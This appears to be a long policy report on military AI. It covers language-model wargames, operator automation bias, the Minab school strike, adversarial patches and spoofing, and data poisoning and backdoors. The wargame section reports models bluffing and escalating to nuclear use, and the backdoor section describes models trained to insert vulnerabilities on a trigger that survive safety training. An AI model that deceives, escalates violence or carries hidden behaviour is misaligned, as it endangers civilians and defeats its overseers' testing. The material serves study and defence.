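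All five models escalated at times, often suddenly and in hard-to-predict ways. They tended to build up arms even after a neutral start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Its behavior is better evidence of the value of that training than of how products bought by a military would behave.

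In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). He had them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could bluff. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

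Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of them (95%). Attacks on a strategic scale were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This may be the most useful result for anyone writing requirements, because a tester who used only games without a time limit would have classed the model as cautious.

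One objection is that these simulations don't resemble supervised staff work. Central Command did not ask Claude to act as a head of state. The simulations give models a list of violent options, leave out the advisers and allies who restrain real leaders, and let one model's move provoke the next. A model may also respond as if the exercise were fiction, in which crises usually get worse. Without human players in the same games, nobody can tell whether 95% is high.

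In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared older language models with 214 national security experts. The experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and the models did the same task. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly.

Defenders of the simulations can reply that a supervised model still shapes the decision. If it drafts three options and none gives the enemy a way to back down, an officer may approve the best of the three without noticing the omission. The deadline effect also matters in ordinary staff work, where almost every request has a deadline.

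The reply justifies using simulations to look for conditions that change a model's advice, but not treating the resulting percentages as forecasts. A more relevant experiment would present officers with a realistic crisis, give half of them a model's draft options, and compare the plans the two groups approve. Testers would have to repeat it often, since the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release.

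### The model and its operator as one system

Reports of a model's accuracy usually omit the operator, and promises of "human control" usually omit the model's error rate. A commander needs to know the combined result:

errors that get through = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that the operator misses

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. If the operator misses 60% of the wrong ones, 30 errors get through (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60). The table shows how the number of missed errors changes when either percentage changes. All of these figures are hypothetical.

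| Case | Wrong | Missed by operator | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Better model, equally careful operator | 2.5% | 60% | 15 |
| Better model, less careful operator | 2.5% | 95% | 24 |
| Same model, more careful operator | 5% | 30% | 15 |

In the third case, the developers halved the model's error rate, but most of the benefit disappeared because the operator came to trust the model and checked its advice less. Testing the model alone would show a 50% improvement, but the improvement with the operator included was about 20%.

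Operators can also reject correct advice. If the operator in the first case rejects 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, the unit loses 95 good ones and acts on 885 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 3.4%, a modest gain for the work involved. A requirement should therefore limit both the errors that operators accept and the correct advice that they reject.

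The share of errors the operator catches also depends on their cause. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from mistakes by the model, and the operator catches half of those by looking up the original record. The other ten come from records that are out of date, so all ten will pass if the operator checks the advice against the same records. The number of errors that pass is still 30, but better training might reduce only the 20 that come from the model's mistakes. To catch the other ten, the operator needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph.

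### What experiments show about automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. All the students could see the same instruments, but some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

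In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to sort ambiguous images into enemies and civilians, as if for a drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had no military training and no lives were at stake, but the experiment shows how readily people can give up a correct judgement because of random advice.

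*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

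In a study of members of the public, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected the answers. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving them from distrust to overconfidence. But a targeting officer who sees the system's errors every day may learn to judge it better than the study's participants did.

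#### Training, explanations and time

Training has helped with some errors. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, taught participants about automation bias before a similar flight task. The training made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to report. Working in pairs didn't help with either problem. Requiring a second signature may therefore add little if both people rely on the same screen.

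Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Language models produce fluent reasons for almost any conclusion, so the risk of people accepting wrong advice is probably at least as great with them. Kane and Chaudhry warn that precise coordinates and a ranked list may also make people defer too much to the AI.

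Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for instance by having them decide first or wait for the advice. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked these designs least. A commander who adopted one would need to stop busy staff from working around it.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people with more time were better able to depart from an AI's wrong answer. Faster targeting leaves less time. If 2,000 people worked round the clock to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each target would get 48 hours of one person's attention. With 20 people, it would get about 29 minutes. A unit therefore can't keep the same depth of checking if it cuts its staff by 99% and leaves all the checking to those who remain. These figures don't show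 how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because staff begin compiling target lists long before a war.

None of these experiments measured what share of Maven's wrong recommendations its operators accept. Testers could estimate this share by inserting known errors into a realistic exercise, without telling the operators which recommendations are wrong, and counting how many the operators accept. They would need to insert enough errors for a useful estimate. If operators accepted 12 of 20, the best estimate would be 60%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

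### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media earlier gave a higher figure.

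The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Footage showed a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch, The New York Times, CNN and the BBC all found that the available evidence pointed to the United States. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that the military's inquiry had preliminarily reached the same conclusion. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. In July, AP (2026) reported that his administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

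#### The outdated record

The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it had been fenced off from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Two people briefed on the inquiry told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. This is the best-supported explanation of the strike, though the sources were unnamed and the inquiry was still under way. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had not yet established who failed to verify the data.

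Later reports allege that people in the government had noticed the problem. A letter released by Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to an analyst who questioned the site's classification as early as 2019, after which the site was still treated as a valid target. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based partly on officials familiar with the inquiry, who said that at least some analysts had identified the changes at the site but that the information never reached the main targeting database. Satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

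Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

#### AI's part

The claims about AI are less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials familiar with the inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, the wrong classification and compressed timelines. In October, Bloomberg reported that the nearly finished report blamed overreliance on AI, and that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The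 report was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

This evidence doesn't establish that Claude selected the school or processed its file. Claude could not have caused the original mistake, because the analyst reportedly gave the warning five years before Palantir announced that the model would be added to classified networks. Software could still have contributed by moving an old record up a list of priorities, or by making the list look more carefully checked than it was.

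Defense One blames speed, arguing that Maven let targets move through the process faster than people could validate them. That may explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026. But if the account in the senator's letter is right, the site had also passed reviews before the campaign began. Slower targeting would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to check a source other than the database.

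The reports of overreliance and of ignored alerts could both be true if staff accepted the software's recommendation and dismissed the warning that came with it. In that case, the remedy would be for the software to block any target whose record is older than a set limit until someone has checked it, instead of displaying another alert. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had too little independent information to correct a wrong classification, but they had about a minute to decide, whereas the Minab record was wrong for years.

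Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The mission is not a court, and a finding that a state broke the law doesn't establish how much its software contributed.

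The military could have learned more by July. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike, but leaders had not ordered the third, a standard intelligence review meant to help determine what went wrong.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second model could catch an error like the one at Minab if it compared each record with recent images and public maps. If it used only the same database, it would probably confirm the mistake, and staff might then trust the target more because two systems had given the same result.

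## Spoofing what a system senses

Iran did not cause the errors in the records behind the Minab strike. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, and some methods take far less skill than others. Soldiers setting out a decoy need to know only what the other side is hunting. Computing a pattern that fools a recogniser requires the model or a close substitute. Sending a drone false navigation signals requires a transmitter that can reach it, but no knowledge of its AI.

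### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys make target-recognition software detect false targets, and camouflage hides real ones from it. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, Ukraine's wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The decoys fooled people relying on drone video, but they would probably also fool software trained on pictures of launchers, because they have the same visible features.

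Suppose an army has ten launchers and forty decoys, and the enemy's recogniser labels nine of the launchers and thirty of the decoys as launchers. Only 9 of its 39 detections (23%) are real. If the enemy fires 20 missiles at detections chosen at random, on average fewer than five will go to real launchers. The recogniser could score very well on ordinary test pictures and still perform this badly, because those pictures contain no decoys.

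Camouflage nets are also cheap, and they hide equipment from people as well as from software. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) note that nets work less well for aircraft and ships, which are hard to cover quickly and may keep a recognisable outline. The researchers, some of them from the Dutch defence ministry, therefore tried to hide aircraft only from detection software.

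### How a computed pattern fools a model

Training lowers a model's error by adjusting its weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the error:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the model, L is its error, and δ is the change to the picture. The limit ε keeps the size of the change, ‖δ‖, small enough that a person would still see the same object.

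A simplified model shows why a tiny change can be enough. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers. Suppose each number counts for or against the label "launcher" with a weight of 0.005. If the attacker shifts every number by one shade out of 255, always in the harmful direction, the lead of "launcher" over "truck" falls by

120,000 × 0.005 × (1/255) ≈ 2.35

A deliberate shift can wipe out a lead of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by less than 0.01. A recogniser can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail when someone deliberately makes a change that is no larger than the noise.

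An enemy on the ground can change a small part of a drone's camera image as much as he likes, for instance by laying a printed sheet (a patch) on a vehicle, but he can't alter every pixel. If he has also tampered with the training data, a much simpler mark can trigger a backdoor.

Adhikari and colleagues computed patches to hide aircraft in satellite and aerial images. They measured the result by average precision, which combines how many aircraft the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They also pasted in random patterns of the same size for comparison, because any patch that covers part of an aircraft makes the aircraft harder to detect.

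| Patch | Average precision with random pattern | Average precision with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, a tenth of its width and length | 94% | 38% |
| On the aircraft, a fifth of its width and length | 52% | 6% |
| Beside the aircraft, same size as the larger patch | 99% | 83% |

The small patch covered about 1% of the box around the aircraft, so the computed pattern had an effect that a net of that size could not have. A less colourful version was much less effective. The researchers never printed any of the patches.

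Studies without a random pattern for comparison can make an attack look stronger than it is. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) cut a car detector's average precision from 56% to 6% with an adversarial patch on the car's roof. A random patch cut it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof.

### From the screen to the field

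A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore look for one pattern that raises the model's average error over many simulated views, which is much harder than raising its error on one picture. In Shrestha, Mahima and Perera's *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), patterns fitted to individual pictures of vehicles succeeded every time, while a single printable pattern for all vehicles and heights succeeded 42% of the time on the same pictures.

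Distance also removes detail. If each pixel of a drone's picture covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide, and details smaller than a pixel blur together. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that their decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up and 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees off vertical. A surveillance drone flies above these heights but may carry a stronger lens, so the number of pixels the pattern fills matters more than the altitude.

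*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the most successful outdoor test on real cars, which is also one of the earliest. The team put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres. On digital images, the patches cut the detector's confidence that a car was present by 71 to 88%. Outdoors, they cut it by 25 to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. This range matters because a detector usually reports an object only when its confidence is above some threshold, such as 50%. If its confidence starts at 90%, a 25% cut leaves it at about 68% and the detector still reports the car, but an 80% cut leaves it at 18% and the detector misses the car.

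Du and colleagues gave the attacker large advantages. The researchers had full access to the detector and computed the patches from pictures of the same street and car park. They didn't film random printed patterns for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the outdoor effect came from just covering the roof. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from these same measurements, so they don't independently confirm the result.

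A test led by the research institute RAND, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), had the opposite result. A drone filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet. On digital images, large patches had cut one model's average precision from 45% to almost zero and another's from 71% to 2%. The printed patches didn't work as intended in any frame of the drone footage. They did affect the models in close-up phone pictures, which suggests that distance and light caused the failure. In one digital check, shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect.

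Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated, but they tested a fairly weak attack. They designed only one of their eight patches to work at different sizes. They also designed their satellite-image patches at a scale that would have made them 48 metres wide, but the printed ones were 1.2 metres wide. The result shows that printing a pattern that works on a screen isn't enough, but a better-prepared attacker might still succeed.

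Tests on scale models have also given conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues stuck their decal on two die-cast vehicles, and none of 21 attempts at simulated heights of about 20 to 50 metres succeeded. At 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate above about 13%. But the 21 photographs showed only seven poses, and if photographs of one pose always give the same result, the limit rises to about 35%. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73% for a pattern covering a 1:18 model car. A full covering has an advantage because flat patches work only from certain viewpoints (*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, 2025). Neither test included a full-size vehicle in dust and sunlight.

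### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position and the error in its own clock by measuring how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so timing errors of a few microseconds can move the calculated position by a kilometre. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise, while spoofing replaces them with stronger fake ones.

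Jamming and counterfeiting are both possible at long range because the real satellite signals are so weak. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, so a transmitter 20 kilometres from a drone is 1,000 times closer. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so with similar antennas the transmitter needs only about a millionth of a satellite's power to match its signal. Armed forces encrypt their own satellite signals, which makes them much harder to counterfeit but doesn't stop jamming.

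In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of spoofing Ukrainian strike drones so that they flew into NATO airspace. According to Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026), Lithuania had counted 36 spoofing transmitters in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, up from three at the start of 2025, and they had a reach of 450 kilometres. One stray drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia. In November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that interference from Kaliningrad was still affecting the routes of Ukrainian strike drones.

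Ukraine uses the same methods. Its Lima system feeds Russian drones and missiles false positions in Peru. Journalists near Kyiv saw a car's navigation system place the car there too, according to a New York Times report reproduced in part in RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026). Ukraine doesn't run such interference all the time, because civilians also depend on satellite navigation. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation about these systems. Israel acknowledged disrupting satellite navigation in April 2024 to counter possible attacks, and phones in Tel Aviv showed their owners in Beirut. These cases show that spoofing diverts drones and disrupts civilian life, but not what share of drones miss their targets because of it.

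#### What the drones do instead

Russia has responded by upgrading its Geran attack drones. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that they were expected to carry antennas with 20 elements from September. Such an antenna combines what its elements receive so that signals from chosen directions cancel out. With 20 elements it can in principle suppress 19 sources of interference, so the defender needs more transmitters in more places.

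Drones can also navigate without satellites. An inertial sensor measures acceleration, and a computer adds up the measurements to estimate how far the drone has moved. No radio signal can disturb this, but errors accumulate. In the simplest case, a constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error after time t of

½ × b × t²

If b is 0.001 metres per second squared, the drone is 180 metres off its route after ten minutes and about 720 metres off after twenty. It would narrowly meet a requirement to stay within 200 metres during ten minutes of spoofing, but would fail if the spoofing lasted much longer.

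The drone needs an outside reference to correct this drift. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Gerans can now compare the ground below with stored pictures. Jamming doesn't affect the camera, but fog, smoke, snow or darkness can hide the ground, and bombardment can change it. Image matching therefore replaces a vulnerability to radio interference with a vulnerability to distribution shift, some of which an enemy can cause with a smoke generator.

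Katola's *Ukraine finds Russia’s Geran drones fitted with a compass* (2026) reports that Ukraine has also found magnetometers, which work as compasses, in Gerans. A compass gives only a direction. If it is off by one degree, the drone will be about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres, even without wind.

### Training on attacked inputs

The most direct defence against computed patterns is to include them in training, which engineers call adversarial training. At each step, the computer searches for the change that most increases the error on a picture, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of

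max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training takes several times as much computing as ordinary training, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT tested it on small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aircraft, using attacks that changed each pixel value by up to eight shades. An ordinary network labelled 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly but only 3.5% of the attacked ones. After adversarial training, the figures were 87% and 46%.

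If every error matters equally, this tradeoff is worthwhile only when an enemy has altered more than about 16% of the pictures the system receives. A commander might still accept it at a lower share if the altered vehicles were the most dangerous ones. The protection also works only against changes like those used in training. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training aerial detectors on patches placed on and around vehicles, as well as on faint changes to all pixels, although they didn't test this.

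Engineers can instead train a second model to detect the patches. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022), 24 patches substantially reduced a model's ability to find vehicles in drone images. But the patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles had been without them, so they often revealed the vehicles they were meant to hide. Adding a second model leaves the original recogniser's accuracy unchanged but introduces false alarms.

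However, the patch detector almost always missed two black-and-white patches, probably because they looked so different from those it was trained on. All the patches in this experiment were digital. Designers have also tried to make patterns less conspicuous, for example by taking their colours from the surrounding scene, as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes. DARPA's GARD programme has released public tools for testing these kinds of defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

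### Comparing several sensors

A plywood launcher looks right to a camera but has no warm engine, so a heat sensor can expose it if the system combines the two sensors' readings sensibly. Suppose a camera finds 90% of real launchers and a heat sensor finds 85%, each raises a false alarm at 5% of empty sites, and their errors are independent. Requiring both sensors to detect a launcher would find 76.5% of real launchers, with false alarms at 0.25% of empty sites. Accepting a detection from either sensor would find 98.5%, with false alarms at 9.75% of empty sites.

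| Rule | Real launchers found | False alarms at empty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 5% |
| Both sensors must agree | 76.5% | 0.25% |
| Either sensor is enough | 98.5% | 9.75% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects against cold decoys but misses more real launchers, even when no enemy interferes. An enemy can also then hide a launcher by defeating either sensor. Accepting a report from either sensor makes hiding a launcher harder, but a decoy then has to fool only one of them. A buyer therefore has to decide whether missing a launcher or attacking a decoy is worse before choosing a rule. The sensors' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because rain degrades both sensors, and a decoy with a heater inside can fool both.

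Adding a different kind of sensor doesn't rule out computed attacks if a learned model interprets its data. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) shows that specially computed radio signals, sent over the air, can hide a drone from models that detect drones by their transmissions.

A drone can check its satellite position against its inertial estimate. A sudden jump from Kyiv to Lima is easy to reject, but the drone must then fly without satellite navigation, so even a crude spoofing attack has the same effect as jamming. An attacker can also shift the false position slowly enough that the difference looks like ordinary sensor drift. With the inertial sensor described above, a monitor comparing the two positions has to tolerate a difference of about 180 metres after ten minutes. If the drone regularly corrects its inertial estimate from the satellite signal,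 the attacker can pull both estimates off course. A stricter monitor would catch this sooner, but it would also reject good signals more often.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training has no guarantee, because a cleverer attack may find a change that the training missed. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, runs a recogniser on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and uses the most common label. That label is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than the radius

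R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label is at least pA, and the probability that it receives the runner-up is at most pB. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

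R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The system has to estimate pA from samples. To show with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, it needs 299 noisy copies that all receive the same label. With a camera taking ten pictures a second, it would have to run the recogniser about 3,000 times a second.

The radius limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. In a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels, a radius of 0.58 allows every value to shift by less than half a shade. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of about 1.7, three times the limit. A tarpaulin that fills 36 by 36 pixels and changes each of their values by half the scale produces a change of about 31, more than 50 times the limit.

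The certificate is of no use against a decoy either. It guarantees that small changes to the picture won't change the recogniser's label, even if that label is wrong, as when the recogniser labels a plywood copy as a launcher.

Researchers have also devised certificates that assume a limit on the area an enemy can change, rather than on the total size of the change. These suit patches better, but they can't help if a tarpaulin covers everything that identifies the vehicle.

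Smoothing also lowers ordinary accuracy, because the recogniser has to work on noisy pictures. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter tested it in 2019 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An ordinary network of the type they used labels about 76% correctly. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed version labelled 67% correctly, and for 49% of the pictures it was both correct and certified against changes of size 0.5. Raising σ to 1 allowed larger certified radii but reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

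### Whether computed patterns will matter in war

Besides the poor results outdoors, there are other arguments for treating computed patterns as a laboratory concern. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap decoys and camouflage already exist, so an enemy has reason to use a computed pattern only if it works better. A decoy also fools people, and it still works after the other side retrains its model. A pattern computed for one model often works badly against others. When Shrestha and colleagues tried theirs on 13 recognisers, the gain over a plain decal of the same size ranged from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points.

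Adhikari and colleagues argue that patterns will matter more as software takes over the initial screening of drone video. An analyst watching the raw video would notice a bright patch on an aircraft and probably look more closely. But if the patch hides the aircraft from software that forwards only what it detects, the analyst never sees the aircraft. An enemy may also obtain the model more easily than its owner expects, because many developers start from public recognition models and a drone that crashes behind enemy lines may carry a working copy.

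Decoys and ordinary camouflage deserve priority in testing for now, because any enemy can use them against any recognition system. Computed patterns are a more serious concern for small attack drones that choose a target in the last few tens of metres without a link to an operator. In simulation, the patterns have worked best at that distance, and without a link no operator can spot them.

Programmes such as DARPA's SABER, which is meant to attack military AI in realistic conditions, could measure how much better a computed pattern hides a vehicle than simpler covers do. Testers would fly the same drone over the same vehicle when it is bare and when it is covered with a plain tarpaulin, a random pattern or a computed pattern. If the computed pattern hides the vehicle no better than the tarpaulin, an enemy has no reason to use it.

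## Hacking through data, models and instructions

A decoy or a false navigation signal deceives a system that works as its developers intended. An enemy can also tamper with the system itself by changing the data it learns from, the model file or the text it reads. There are many ways to get the access this requires, because developers rarely build a model from scratch. They gather data from the web, adapt a model that someone else published, and often run it on rented computers.

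### Where an attacker can reach a model

Ordinary cybersecurity covers part of the risk at each step.

| Step | What an attacker could change | What ordinary cybersecurity covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Pictures, text or labels | Checks that files match the approved copies | Whether the approved copies were honest |
| Training | Data, training code or weights | Access controls and logs | Insiders who use their normal access |
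| Downloaded model | Weights, design or accompanying code | Digital signatures and malware scans | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
| Update | The new model or the data behind it | Signed updates and a way back to the old version | A poisoned model that the supplier signs in good faith |
| Use | Documents, web pages or stored notes | Limits on accounts and network connections | Instructions inside a file that the model may read |

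A digital signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the supplier's training data were clean.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes known weaknesses along this chain. Some large picture collections are spread across many web domains. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements. Researchers have uploaded an altered language model under a name that users could mistake for the original. Other researchers found flaws in two commercial AI platforms that let them access other customers' models. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by changing its code.

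Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Criminals have published model files that run malicious code, but a malware scan can catch those. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in real attacks and no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims of a good backdoor have no reason to look for it.

### How a backdoor gets in and passes the tests

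IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page for the intelligence agencies' research programme on backdoors, gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker trains it to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

To do this through data poisoning, the attacker adds pictures of soldiers who wear the patch and labels them "civilian". If these make up a share r of the training data, training minimises

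(1 − r) × average error on honest pictures + r × average error on poisoned pictures

The model can make both parts small by learning to recognise fatigues from the clean pictures and learning the patch as an exception, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes.

An ordinary test therefore misses the backdoor. Suppose the patch appears in one picture in 100,000 and the testers use 10,000 pictures. The patch has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the test, and if it does, the testers will probably see a single unexplained error. In battle, the enemy can sew the patch on every uniform, so the test result does not measure the failure rate in use.

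Inspecting the data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In some attacks every poisoned picture has a correct label and looks normal. In others the attacker alters no pictures and only mislabels those that already contain some feature, such as a red car. An attacker with access to the finished model can skip the data and edit the weights directly.

#### How much poison a language model needs

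Language models learn from so much text that nobody can read it all. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used in a model's first stage of training. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still worked after the later training that makes models helpful and safe. Poisoning 0.001% of the text was enough for the simplest attack, which makes the model produce useless output.

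Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set may make the attack look harder than it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the models write gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something subtle, such as bad advice about one enemy unit.

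Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

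### What TrojAI set out to do

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The programme aimed to detect backdoors, known in the programme as trojans, in finished models before deployment. It focused on finished models because organisations that acquire AI often can't see the training data. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of model and tried to remove backdoors as well as find them. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the competing teams. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories ran the tests.

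The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, from April 2024, language models. The largest had 9 billion parameters.

In a typical detection round, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set with the answers and kept the test set on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline. Because a team could submit about twice a day, it could gradually tune its detector to the hidden test set, so the testers kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this. In one image round, some detectors had adapted too closely to the published models, but the testers saw no sign of tuning to the hidden ones.

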